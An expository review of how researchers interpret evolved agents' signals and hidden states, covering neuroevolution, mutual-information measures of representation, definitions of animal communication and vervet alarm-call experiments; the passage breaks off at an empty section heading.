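# Interpreting the signals and internal states of evolved agents

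## Evolved agents, their recordings and what counts as communication

An evolved agent is a simulated or physical agent whose controller developed through repeated selection and mutation, rather than through human design or gradient descent, the usual way of fitting a neural network by making small corrections to its weights. Researchers in robotics, artificial life and cognitive science have evolved such agents to catch falling objects, forage and hide from predators. The method produces working behaviour but no explanation of it. Nobody decided what any unit inside the controller should represent, or what the tones or flashes that some agents send each other should mean. Researchers have to work out both afterwards from recordings of what the agent sensed, what happened inside it and what it did.

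Both tasks have a history outside artificial evolution. Neuroscientists have the same trouble saying what a recorded cell's activity is about. Biologists have argued for decades over when an animal's signal counts as communication. Carazo and Font report in *Putting information back into biological communication* that this lack of agreement has led some authors to doubt whether a definition is possible.

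### How evolution produces a controller

The experimenter first fixes the body, the sensors, the task and usually the layout of the network, none of which will evolve. The genome is a list of the remaining numbers, such as connection weights. Evolution starts from a population of random genomes. Each genome specifies an agent's controller, the agent goes through some trials, and a formula turns the outcome into a task score called fitness. The genomes with higher fitness become parents. Their offspring inherit the list with small random changes (mutations), often after the program has spliced two parents' lists together, and the cycle repeats for many generations. A run is one such series of generations from a random start.

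Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, evolved agents for a task in which pairs had to reach safe cover before a predator struck. Each population held 30 genomes, of which five became parents and the best passed unchanged to the next generation. Mutation shifted 5 percent of an offspring's genes by a random amount between −1 and 1, and a run lasted 150 generations. Fitness was 0.9 times the survival rate in the worst of 20 trials plus 0.1 times the average across all 20, so one bad trial sharply lowered an agent's fitness. Nunley did more than 2,000 runs, and about 5 percent of them ended with a perfect score.

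A claim about what tends to evolve needs many runs, because the agents in one population are close relatives and a trait that all 30 share may have come by chance from a single ancestor. The sample size is therefore the number of runs, not the number of agents.

A fitness formula specifies what an agent must achieve but not how. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses an agent that moves sideways under falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The formula scored only the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of each of 24 trials, rewarding small distances for circles and large ones for diamonds. Seven of 14 runs scored above 90 percent, and the best agent reached 99.83 percent after 80 generations. The formula did not prescribe this agent's strategy, which is to centre the object in its field of view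 and then sweep back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent is directly below it; if it is a diamond, the agent stops sweeping and moves far to the side.

The agent also had weaknesses that the score did not reflect. Its performance fell to 97.08 percent on 10,000 random starting positions, and it did poorly on circles in two broad regions between the 24 starting positions used during evolution. It always catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because its body, its network and the scene are mirror-symmetric, so nothing makes it move to one side.

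### The networks and the record they leave

Both of these agents run on a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a small network whose units feed back on each other and change at their own speeds. In a form equivalent to Nunley's, each unit $i$ obeys

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau_i}\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,o_j + \sum_k v_{ki}\,I_k - y_i\Big), \qquad o_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_j+\theta_j)}}$$

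Here $y_i$ is the unit's activation and $\tau_i$ its time constant. The weight $w_{ji}$ sets how strongly unit $j$ drives unit $i$. Unit $j$'s output $o_j$ is its activation squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and the bias $\theta_j$ shifts the level at which that unit becomes active. The $I_k$ are external inputs, with weights $v_{ki}$. The two sums raise or lower the activation, while the term $-y_i$ pulls it back towards zero. A unit with a small $\tau_i$ follows its inputs closely, while one with a large $\tau_i$ changes slowly and so keeps a trace of earlier inputs. Feedback between units can also keep a trace going after the input has stopped. The network therefore has no separate memory store that an analyst could inspect. Nunley's controllers have five hidden units and 83 evolved numbers, few enough to print on a page, but reading those numbers does not reveal what the network does.

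A Markov Brain is a controller made of binary units connected by logic gates, in which evolution sets both the wiring and the gates' rules. A gated recurrent network is a controller with adjustable gates that determine how much of its old state it keeps at each step and how much it overwrites. Engineers normally train these networks by gradient descent instead of evolving them.

A simulator can log all of the following at every time step.

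| Series | What it contains | In Nunley's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The state of the world, sensed or not | Positions, the cover type of each cell, the predator's target |
| Sensors | What reaches the agent at that moment | Two inputs for cover, two for the warning |
| Hidden units | Activations that are neither sensors nor outputs | Five activations |
| Emitted signal | What the agent puts on the channel | One output, rounded to 0 or 1 |
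| Received signal | What arrives from the channel | The partner's output plus the agent's own previous output |
| Actions | What the body does | Two movement outputs |

The distinction between an agent's environment and its sensory input is useful. Only one agent in each of Nunley's pairs gets the warning, so the predator's target is part of both agents' environment but reaches only one agent's sensors. If the other agent's hidden units still track the target, the information came by another route, probably the communication channel.

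Beer doubts that researchers should be searching for contents in hidden units at all. In Beer's view, the nervous system, body and environment produce behaviour together, so it cannot be attributed to any one of them, and an internal state matters less for any content an observer assigns to it than for how it affects the agent's response to what comes next. Measuring information does not resolve this dispute, because it can show that two series depend on each other, and by how much, but not whether that dependence should be called a representation.

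### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, then

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$. Conditional mutual information asks the same thing of someone who already knows a third variable $Z$:

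$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

In a made-up recording of 100 time steps, an agent with a light has food within reach in 50 steps. The light is on in 40 of those 50 steps, and in 10 of the 50 steps without food. It is on half the time overall, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once we know whether food is within reach, we can predict the light correctly 80% of the time, and its remaining entropy is 0.72 bits. The mutual information between light and food is therefore 0.28 bits. If the light is also on exactly when the agent's wheels are still, the state of the wheels fully determines the light, so the conditional mutual information between light and food, given the wheels, is zero.

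The light can still be useful as a sign of food, since another agent that sees the light but not the wheels could gain the full 0.28 bits. The choice of $Z$ depends on the question, and for a claim about receivers it should be whatever information the receiver already has. Conditioning can also raise the mutual information. Two independent fair coin tosses share no information, but for someone who knows whether they match, each toss determines the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

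Mutual information is also symmetric, so the value between food and the light is 0.28 bits whichever is listed first. It therefore can't show whether food caused the light, the wheels caused it, or some hidden unit drove both. Transfer entropy measures how much one series' past improves prediction of another's next value, given that other series' own past. This adds an order in time but still doesn't prove a cause. Analysts commonly sort CTRNN activations, which can take any value, into bins before counting, and the result depends on the bins. Short recordings tend to give a positive estimate even for unrelated series.

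Measuring a signal's information in bits does not tell us its content. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, illustrates this with hermit crabs. Brian Hazlett and William Bossert watched pairs of crabs in the 1960s and counted 6,138 displays, 1,121 of which were large extensions of the claw-bearing leg. They used such frequencies to calculate the entropy of the whole repertoire. Because that figure is an average, it is the same for every display, even if one were a threat and another a retreat.

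### Four claims about one signal

Suppose an agent's light comes on near food and other agents gather round it. An observer who calls this communication may have any of four things in mind:

1. The light correlates with something, such as the food, the agent's own sensors or what the agent does next.
2. Other agents respond to the light, and would have behaved differently without it.
3. The response benefits someone: the sender, the receivers or both.
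4. The light and the response evolved because of that effect.

Researchers who study communication between artificial agents call the first two positive signalling, a statistical dependence between an agent's signal and what it senses or does, and positive listening, a change in a receiver's behaviour that the signal causes. A log is enough to show positive signalling. Positive listening can't safely be inferred from a log, since agents that gather at a light may simply have seen the food, so researchers have to change or remove the signal and observe the result. To establish a benefit, they compare fitness with the channel open and with it blocked. No experiment on the finished agent can fully settle the claim about evolution, because that claim concerns the past.

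*Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) describes a simulation in which signalling and responding did not always occur together. Agents wander over a grid with food at scattered points, and each has a light. Two evolved numbers set how readily an agent uses its light and how closely that use follows the presence of food. Two more set how readily it moves and how strongly it heads for the nearest light. The product of the first pair is the score for signalling, and the product of the second pair is the score for responding. By this measure, there is communication when both scores are close to 1.

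When all four numbers started at zero, communication never appeared in 500 runs of 1,000 generations each, although it would have benefited the agents. Blythe and Scott-Phillips then started some populations with one half of communication already in place. In one condition, every agent lit up on food and none of them moved, which is perfect positive signalling with no listening. In another, agents were disposed to head for any light, but none ever lit one. Communication could now evolve from either starting point, and it did so more readily where the lights came first, because an agent that moves about finds more food even if it never meets a light, whereas lighting up brings no benefit until another agent follows the light. Once the experimenters cancelled this advantage of moving, they could no longer detect a difference between the two starting points. They deliberately let agents see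 only the lights of others with identical settings, so no agent stood to gain by misleading the rest.

The click rate of a rattlesnake's rattle is a case where everything holds except the claim about evolution. The rattle probably evolved to ward off predators, but its click rate also rises with the snake's body temperature, and its dominant frequency correlates with the snake's size. Stegmann recounts that California ground squirrels use both, and that they grow more vigilant at the rattle of a warm snake, which is more agile and more dangerous than a cold one. So the click rate correlates with temperature, the squirrels respond to it, and they benefit. Yet nobody thinks that snakes evolved to rattle faster when warm in order to inform squirrels. The rattle is a signal in that it wards off predators, but its click rate is a cue to the snake's temperature, meaning a feature that others can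 exploit for information but that did not evolve for that effect.

### Three definitions of communication

The standard view in ethology, the study of animal behaviour, is that communication transfers information from a sender to a receiver. The evidence needed to show this depends on the sense of "information", and Stegmann finds three in use. In the weakest sense, a signal carries information about whatever it correlates with, so a log that shows positive signalling is enough. Both sides in the 1970s dispute over the honeybee's dance used this sense. They agreed that the dance carried information about where food was, and disagreed only about whether other bees used that information.

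A stronger sense requires that the receiver can predict something from the signal. Stegmann gives the example of a red deer stag that initially considers its rival equally likely to be weak or strong. If strong stags have an 80 percent chance of roaring frequently and weak ones a 5 percent chance, then by Bayes' theorem frequent roaring lowers the probability that the rival is weak from 50 percent to 6. Evidence for information in this sense has to include the receiver. The most demanding sense requires the signal to call up a mental representation in the receiver, which is even harder to demonstrate. Computer scientists often start from a looser definition than any of these. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications on languages that arise among artificial agents, treats communication as a transfer or exchange of signals open to interpretation,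 including signals that nobody intended.

In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed explaining signals without the concept of information. They argued that signals evolve to manipulate receivers. A signal spreads because it gets receivers to act in ways that benefit the sender, even at the receivers' own expense. Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan revived the argument in 2009. *Redefining animal signaling* (Owren et al., 2010), by the same three researchers, made influence the central function of signalling. They objected that talk of encoded information is circular and conflicts with the mathematical theory its defenders appeal to. On this view, evidence of communication must show that the signal affects the receiver and benefits the sender, but not that it correlates with anything.

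The usual objection to the manipulation view is that receivers evolve too, and would stop responding to signals that harmed them. Krebs and Dawkins themselves conceded in 1984 that receivers use regularities in a sender's behaviour to predict what it will do, which gives information a role again. Rendall and his colleagues reply that influence need not harm the receiver. Males of some *Engystomops* frog species add a "chuck" to their mating call, and females prefer calls with a chuck even in a species whose males never make one. The preference therefore seems to be older than the chuck, which exploits it without harming the females, though later work has challenged parts of this history.

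In 2003, John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A cue is not a signal because it did not evolve for its effect on others. A shove is not a signal either, because it moves another animal without relying on an evolved response. Thom Scott-Phillips tightened the definition in 2008. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* gives his revised condition, that the response must have evolved to be affected by that act or structure. This change could affect whether the frogs' chuck counts as a signal. If the females' preference evolved for some other reason, before any male chucked, the chuck arguably meets the 2003 condition but not the 2008 one.

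Maynard Smith and Harper kept the word "information" out of their adaptationist definition, but, as Stegmann notes, they did not deny that signals carry information. The adaptationist and informational accounts can still classify the same case differently. Palazzolo's *What is Animal Communication?* (2026) gives the example of an involuntary groan of pain. The groan counts as communication on the informational account because it raises the probability that a listener assigns to pain. It does not count on the adaptationist account if groaning did not evolve to influence listeners. Palazzolo also points out that the adaptationist account leaves out human languages and improvised gestures, which people learn or invent. For the same reason, it applies to agents trained by gradient descent only by analogy, with training in the place of natural selection.

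Showing that a signal evolved because of its effect on receivers takes historical evidence. For animals, researchers have to compare related species and guess what their ancestors were like. This evidence is easier to get in artificial evolution, where an experimenter can save every generation and find out whether the signal or the response came first. The experimenter can also evolve new populations in which receivers cannot detect the signal. If agents in those populations still turn on their lights near food, the lights' effect on receivers cannot be the reason they do so.

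### What the vervet playbacks separated

The best-known test of listening in animals involves vervet monkeys, which live in troops in the African savannah. In the 1960s Thomas Struhsaker recorded 64 hours of their calls and noticed that they gave different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys also escape from each predator in a different way. Observation alone could not show that the calls caused the escapes, because a monkey that runs up a tree after a leopard call may have seen the leopard. For more than a decade, according to SAPIENS, most researchers thought the monkeys were responding to the predator and not the call.

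Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, played recorded alarms from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was present, so the sight or smell of one could not explain the monkeys' reactions. Leopard alarms made the monkeys run into trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down. These differences rule out a general escape routine triggered by any sudden noise. Loudness, which might have reflected how frightened the caller was, had no significant effect on the type of response. Simulated agents allow a stricter test, because the experimenter can swap one message for another and hold every other input of the receiver fixed.

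The experiment established positive listening. How specific the calls are is a question about positive signalling, and the answer depends on which calls are sampled. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) describes a statistical classifier that assigned 98.7 percent of female vervets' alarm calls to the right predator. When Fischer's group added similar-sounding calls from fights within and between troops, the figure dropped to 71.4 percent, mostly because the classifier confused fighting calls with eagle alarms. In monkeys and evolved agents alike, a correlation between signal and situation has been shown only for the range of situations recorded.

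Later playbacks also cast doubt on the idea that each call works like a word with its own fixed reaction. Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett (2014), in *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops*, found that South African vervets most often just looked towards the sound. *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys* (Ducheminsky, 2013), the thesis behind that article, reports that in the ten seconds after a playback, 22 of 154 monkeys took evasive action that suited the predator, 18 took action that did not, and 114 took none. The monkeys did listen, since they quickly turned towards the loudspeaker. However, the experiment did not exactly repeat the original study. The troops were larger, and the loudspeaker stood 32 metres away on average, against roughly 15 in 1980. Distance seems to matter, because monkeys further from the sound were less likely to take evasive action.

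Playbacks to monkeys test the calls' effect on only one possible audience, which limits what they can show about why the calls evolved. Isbell and Bidner (2016) point out that vervets go on calling at a leopard well after the whole troop has seen it, which would be odd if the calls served only to warn. In *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) alarm calls to leopards (Panthera pardus)*, they report on monkeys and leopards that wore GPS collars in Laikipia, Kenya. Leopards within 200 metres changed direction and quickly moved away after the monkeys called, whereas they kept going forward when the monkeys stayed silent. The calls may have evolved partly because of this effect on leopards. But vervets call when they have spotted a leopard, and it might turn back because it can tell that it has lost the advantage of surprise, whether or not they call. Separating these explanations would require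 playing the calls to leopards with no monkeys present.

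## What a block-catching agent's hidden states hold beyond its senses

Anything wired to a sensor will correlate with whatever the sensor detects, so a hidden unit's correlation with the world may be trivial. To show that an agent remembers something, researchers need to find information in its hidden units that its sensors are not currently supplying. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) proposed a measure of this information and tracked it over thousands of generations. They were replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent machines could do without internal models of the world.

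### The task and the controllers

The task adapts Beer's circle-and-diamond task so that an agent needs memory to succeed. The agent sits on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one cell down and one cell sideways at each step, and land after 20 steps. At each step, the agent can move one cell left or right or stay still. It has to be under a small block (two cells wide) when the block lands, and clear of a large one (four cells wide).

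Four sensors point upwards, two on each side of a two-cell blind spot. They can produce eight patterns, of which only three identify the block. If both inner sensors are on and both outer ones are off, the block is large and covers the blind spot. If a single inner sensor is on and the others are off, the block is small and half of it is over the blind spot. The other five patterns are ambiguous. For example, all four sensors are off both when nothing is overhead and when a small block is exactly over the blind spot. The agent also has to work out which way the block is moving, which takes readings from at least two steps.

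Every agent went through 80 trials, which covered all combinations of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions. An agent's fitness was the fraction of trials it got right. Each controller had 16 nodes: four sensors, ten hidden units and two outputs that moved the agent. One experiment used Markov Brains as controllers, and the other used neural networks, whose hidden units take any value between −1 and 1. Evolution could rewire both kinds. Marstaller and colleagues did 200 runs with each kind, using populations of 100 genomes and 10,000 generations per run. They then traced the best final agent's ancestors back to the random start and tested the agents along this line of descent.

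### Taking out what the sensors already show

Let $E$ be the state of the environment, $S$ the state of the sensors and $M$ the state of the controller's other units. $M$ includes the two outputs as well as the hidden units, because the network can read its outputs back and so use them as memory. The measure, called $R$ for representation, is the conditional mutual information between environment and internal state, given the sensors:

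$$R = I(E;M \mid S) = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

$R$ therefore measures how much the other units reveal about the environment once the sensor states are known. It also equals $H(M \mid S) - H(M \mid E, S)$, which shows why a camera scores zero. The light on its chip completely determines the image it stores, so knowing $S$ leaves no uncertainty about $M$, and both terms are zero. The plain mutual information $I(E;M)$ would give the same camera a very high score.

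This rules out only a copy of the current reading. A camera that stored the previous frame would score above zero whenever that frame contained information missing from the current one. A positive $R$ therefore shows that the controller retains something, but it may only be delaying its input.

Two made-up examples show what $R$ measures. In the first, small and large blocks are equally likely, and the block has moved out of view, so the sensors are off whatever its size. If the block was large, a hidden unit turned on earlier and has stayed on. The sensors alone leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the size, and the hidden unit removes it, so $R$ is 1 bit.

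In the second example, a sensor is on half the time regardless of the block's size. The hidden unit combines a memory of the size with the sensor's current state, and is on exactly when the two differ. Logicians call this operation exclusive or, or XOR. The four cases are equally likely:

| Block is large ($E$) | Sensor ($S$) | Hidden unit ($M$ = $E$ XOR $S$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
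| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden unit is on in half the cases with a small block and half the cases with a large one, so on its own it shares 0 bits with the size. But an active unit means a large block when the sensor is off and a small one when the sensor is on, so $R$ is again 1 bit. An analyst who only correlated hidden units with block size would miss this unit.

In general, $R = I(E;M) - I(E;M;S)$, where the last term is the information that all three variables share. For the camera, this term is positive and equals $I(E;M)$, so $R$ is zero. In the XOR example it is −1, so subtracting it raises $R$. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) reports that the term is mostly negative. Conditioning on the sensors therefore usually adds more information than it removes, and some of what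 the hidden units hold can be interpreted only in combination with the current sensor reading. *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015) gives a popular description of $R$ as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed", which doesn't fit well with this result, since the XOR unit would reveal nothing about the block without its sensor.

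### How R changed as the agents evolved

The 80 trials of 20 steps each give 1,600 possible states of the world. Marstaller and colleagues did not expect an agent to tell them all apart, so they reduced $E$ to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. The first feature follows from the sensors, so it can't contribute to $R$ if all the recordings come from the same time step. $R$ is then at most 3 bits. Hintze and colleagues later used only the other three features.

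Marstaller and colleagues generated 100,000 random controllers of each kind to see how much $R$ arises by chance. High fitness was very rare among them, and the two kinds had similar distributions of both fitness and $R$. Average fitness and $R$ then rose over the generations of evolution, and both rose further in Markov Brains than in neural networks. By the end, 18 of the 200 Markov Brain runs had reached a perfect score. No neural network did, though the best got 77 of the 80 trials right.

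Any two quantities that climb over time will correlate, so a comparison between finished runs is more informative. Among Markov Brains, runs with higher $R$ also tended to have higher fitness, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among neural networks, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (−0.10, p = 0.15). Marstaller and colleagues speculate that neural networks find it harder to form memories because their units can only add up weighted inputs and squash the result, whereas logic gates can compute anything. This might explain why $R$ was lower in neural networks, but not why the fitter networks had no more of it than the others. In an earlier experiment with fixed wiring, $R$ had stayed roughly constant even as the networks' fitness rose. Marstaller and colleagues still conclude that $R$ should predict an agent's long-term adaptive success, but their results support this only for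 Markov Brains.

A second measure shows how far the sensors control the agent's movements. Predictive information is the mutual information between the sensors at one step and the outputs at the next:

$$I_{\text{pred}} = I(S_t; A_{t+1})$$

The outputs can share at most 2 bits of information with the latest sensor reading, because there are two outputs and both are binary. In Markov Brains, this shared information rose at first and then fell as evolution continued, while in neural networks it increased slightly overall. The entropy of the outputs stayed fairly constant, so the fall was not due to more erratic movement. Something other than the latest sensor reading was increasingly determining what the Markov Brains did. It could have been older sensor readings, but these must have passed through the controller's other units, since the sensors store nothing.

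A skilled agent can therefore have low predictive information. Edlund and colleagues had already explained why in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011). Agents without memory are fittest when the information shared between their sensors and actions is highest, but this no longer holds once memory influences the actions. Their agents ran through a maze where a beacon at each door showed which way to go next. One agent from generation 49,000 stored the beacon's signal in a single bit and moved in the right direction after leaving the door.

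Marstaller and colleagues also calculated $R$ separately for each feature and each unit, in one Markov Brain with a perfect score and in its ancestors. Some units held information about one feature and others about several, and this division changed over the generations. The whole network reduces to eight logical rules, one for each hidden or output unit that does anything. Under one rule, unit 6 is on if, at the previous step, unit 4 was off and either unit 6 or the first sensor was on. Unit 6 is a simple memory that the sensor switches on and unit 4 resets. Other rules involve up to seven units, and even with all eight rules written out, it isn't clear how the network catches blocks.

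The researchers then compared the internal state with the environment one, two and three steps earlier. $R$ was highest at two steps. They take this as evidence of memory, since the agent needs about two steps to tell which way the block is moving. However, they still conditioned on the current sensor readings, which does not remove the information in the readings from two steps earlier, so delayed copies of those readings may account for part of the peak.

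### What R can miss

Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that the four features reflect their own beliefs about what mattered. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) considers this a problem for any measure that requires an observer to choose the features first, because the resulting information is meaningful to the observer but may mean nothing to the agent. Albantakis also notes that agents with ten hidden units reached only about 0.6 bits in this kind of task, and suggests that they need little information about the categories beyond what their sensors provide.

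Apart from sampling error, the low figure of 0.6 bits is a minimum, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Any information the hidden units carry about a summary of the environment is also information about the environment itself, so a poor choice of features can only lower the figure. An agent might, for instance, keep track of how many more cells it must move to get clear of the block, which none of the four features describes.

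$R$ is also harder to measure in the neural networks, because their hidden units take continuous values. Marstaller and colleagues recorded every value below zero as 0 and every other value as 1. They argue that this does not bias $R$, because the corrections for dividing a continuous variable into bins cancel out. But the cancellation is exact only when the bins are very narrow, and here each unit had just two. A unit that settled at 0.2 for small blocks and 0.9 for large ones would be recorded as 1 in both cases, even though the two values could affect the rest of the network differently. Recording the values this way can only lower the measured $R$ of the neural networks, and it doesn't affect Markov Brains, which are already binary. It could explain part of the gap in $R$ between the two kinds, and perhaps also why $R$ did not correlate with fitness in neural networks.

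Later work by the same group handled this differently. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) stopped splitting each unit's values at the median, which forces every unit to be "on" exactly half the time, and instead used a clustering method to find two natural groups. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem by using neural networks that round their own memory to 0 or 1 at every step, so the recorded values are the ones the network works with.

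### Whether the agent uses what it holds

The most serious objection is that $R$ shows only that information is present, not that the agent uses it. Schossau and colleagues themselves point out that an agent could represent an approaching threat and not respond, or could score well by relying on its sensors alone. Albantakis agrees and extends the point to decoders, programs that learn to predict features of the world from brain activity. A decoder may succeed using information that the brain never uses.

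The fall in predictive information indicates that internal states increasingly drove the Markov Brains' movements, but it does not show that the part of those states that correlates with the block drove them.

Schossau and colleagues rewarded $R$ directly in 128 runs of the block task by multiplying each agent's usual score by a factor that grew with its $R$. These populations improved faster and ended up with higher average fitness than populations selected on performance alone. This suggests that the information is useful, but their explanation implies that agents can hold it without using it. A mutation that puts information about the block into a hidden unit may not affect behaviour at first, and would normally disappear by chance. Rewarding $R$ keeps the mutation in the population until another mutation connects that unit to the agent's movements.

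Albantakis recommends intervening in the network by putting it into every possible state equally often and measuring how much a particular state of one unit narrows down what the network does next. This separates causes from correlations. It can show that a unit affects other units, but finding out whether the unit's information about the block affects the catch requires testing the agent on the task.

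Marstaller and colleagues performed knockouts, holding a unit permanently at 0 or 1 and measuring fitness again. They used these only to find units with no function, and did not check whether knocking out the units with the highest $R$ reduced fitness the most.

In 2023, Hintze and Adami made a comparison of this kind in networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits by gradient descent. These networks were not evolved, but knockouts present the same difficulties in evolved controllers. The researchers measured relay information, their term for the information that a set of hidden units shares with both the input and the output, given the state of the remaining hidden units. As a control, they combined ten small networks, each of which had learned to recognise a single digit with two hidden units, so they knew in advance which units mattered for which digit. Relay information accounted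 for at least 75 percent of the variation in knockout damage in this control and at least 45 percent in an ordinary network with the same number of hidden units.

Knockouts can also give misleading results. If two units carry the same information, the network can lose either without harm, so removing them one at a time will suggest that neither matters. The result also depends on the replacement value. A unit that is always at 1 seems useless if the experimenter fixes it at 1, but fixing it at −1 may ruin the network's performance, even though a constant unit carries no information. In the block task, a more direct test of whether the agent uses a hidden unit's information about size would be to give the unit the value it takes when a block of the other size falls along the same path. If the agent then treated a small block as a large one, that information would have to be guiding its movements.

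### Information spread across units

Single-unit tests work best when each unit has a separate function, which evolution does not guarantee. Bohm and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest set of units that together predict a feature, and called the size of that set the feature's fragmentation. They evolved Markov Brains to repeat a stream of random bits after delays of one, three, five, seven and eight steps, and 100 of 250 runs reached a perfect score. In one of these, two memory units each carried 0 bits of information about the bit from eight steps earlier when analyzed alone, but their XOR predicted it perfectly. The network had combined the old bit with a newer one by XOR, then applied XOR with the newer bit again, which cancelled it and left the old one. Bohm and colleagues often found networks using this roundabout method to delay a bit by a step.

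They also evolved agents for a harder task with blocks of three widths, in which the agent had to catch middle-width blocks only if they were moving right. Even perfect agents held surprisingly little information about the block, including in the last quarter of its fall. By then, one of them held only the direction to move in and had lost any information about the block's size. Bohm and colleagues suggest that an agent may discard the details once it has settled on a response, or may use its position relative to the block as a form of memory outside the network. Either would leave little to find in the hidden units, even if the agent performed well.

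How far information spreads also depends on the kind of network. Hintze and colleagues evolved three kinds of controller for the two-size task, with 400 runs each. Agents scored perfectly in 154 runs with Markov Brains, 130 with ordinary recurrent networks, in which every unit connects to every other, and 64 with long short-term memory networks, a common kind of gated recurrent network. For every perfect agent, they calculated how much information each hidden unit held about the block's size, location and direction, given the sensors. They measured how much the features overlapped within a unit by taking the smaller value from each pair of features and adding these up. A unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A unit that holds information about only one feature scores zero. They applied the same calculation to pairs of units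 to measure how widely each feature was spread.

By both measures, information was most concentrated in Markov Brains and most spread out in ordinary recurrent networks, with the gated networks in between. When Hintze and colleagues replaced some sensor readings with random ones, Markov Brains kept the largest share of their performance and ordinary recurrent networks the smallest. The researchers conclude that spreading information out makes a controller vulnerable to noise.

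The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The trend is fitted to only three data points, the averages of the three kinds of network, and these networks also differ in their wiring and in whether their units are binary. The overlap score is also flawed, because doubling the information in every unit doubles the score even though the information is no more spread out. And because the method examines one unit at a time, it misses XOR pairs like those that Bohm and colleagues found in Markov Brains.

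### Evolved and gradient-trained networks

All three kinds of network in that comparison had evolved, so the differences between them can't be due to the training method. Hintze and Adami (2022) tested the effect of training method in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* by keeping the network the same and varying only how it learned. They evolved 50 recurrent networks with 16 recurrent units each, and trained another 50 by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the corrections in gradient descent. The networks had to classify blocks by size, brightness and side after seeing them for two of four time steps, but did not control a moving agent. All 100 learned the task perfectly.

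The two groups had similar overall distributions of connection weights, though the evolved networks had more weights near zero. Hintze and Adami then measured transfer entropy from sets of units to a single unit. Transfer entropy per unit in the set was highest for sets of three in the evolved networks and sets of two in the backpropagation networks. Adding noise to the weights also reduced performance less in the evolved networks. Hintze and Adami suggest that the larger sets protect the information by storing it redundantly. The difference in robustness is clear, but this explanation relies on transfer entropy between units, which did not correlate with how much a network depended on the connections between them, for sets of any size.

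Networks that draw pictures show a larger contrast. On the website Picbreeder, visitors chose pictures they liked, and the networks that had drawn them became parents of the next set. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined some of these networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the hidden units of a network evolved to draw a butterfly had simple, symmetrical patterns of activity, while a second network, trained by gradient descent to copy the picture, produced a nearly identical butterfly from irregular, asymmetrical patterns. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a trained network might have similar order spread across its units. They took a network trained to copy a skull and recombined its units along the main directions in which their activity varied. The patterns became slightly more orderly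 but remained far less so than those of the evolved skull network.

This comparison does not isolate evolution as the cause. The Picbreeder networks reached their pictures through a long series of human choices, while the copies had a fixed target from the start. Sheppard and colleagues have since obtained more regular hidden patterns with gradient descent alone. They added a second network that learns to compress the first one's hidden activity, and trained the first to draw the picture while keeping that activity easy to compress. So gradient descent does not always produce disorderly networks, though it did here, when the only goal was to match the picture.

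Another comparison involves spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models* reports that its first gradient-trained networks left the connections among the recurrent units unchanged and learned only how to read out the existing activity. In the evolved networks, the recurrent connections did change. The paper attributes the difference to the training method, but the evolved networks had a different task, which could also have caused it.

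## Following information over time in an agent that compares two sizes

The measure $R$ pools every time step of every trial into one figure, so it can show that a controller holds information about a block, but not when the information arrived or how long it lasted. In 2015, Randall Beer and Paul Williams followed information from moment to moment in an agent that compares the sizes of two objects. The objects fall one after the other, and the agent has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The task requires memory because the first object is gone by the time the agent has to respond.

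An evolved continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN) controls the agent, which watches the first object passively and then has to move under the second or away from it. Beer and Williams analysed the agent twice, once with information theory and once with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer treats the two theories as different ways of looking at the same agent, and thinks it is more useful to ask what we can learn from each than which is right.

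### Information at each moment

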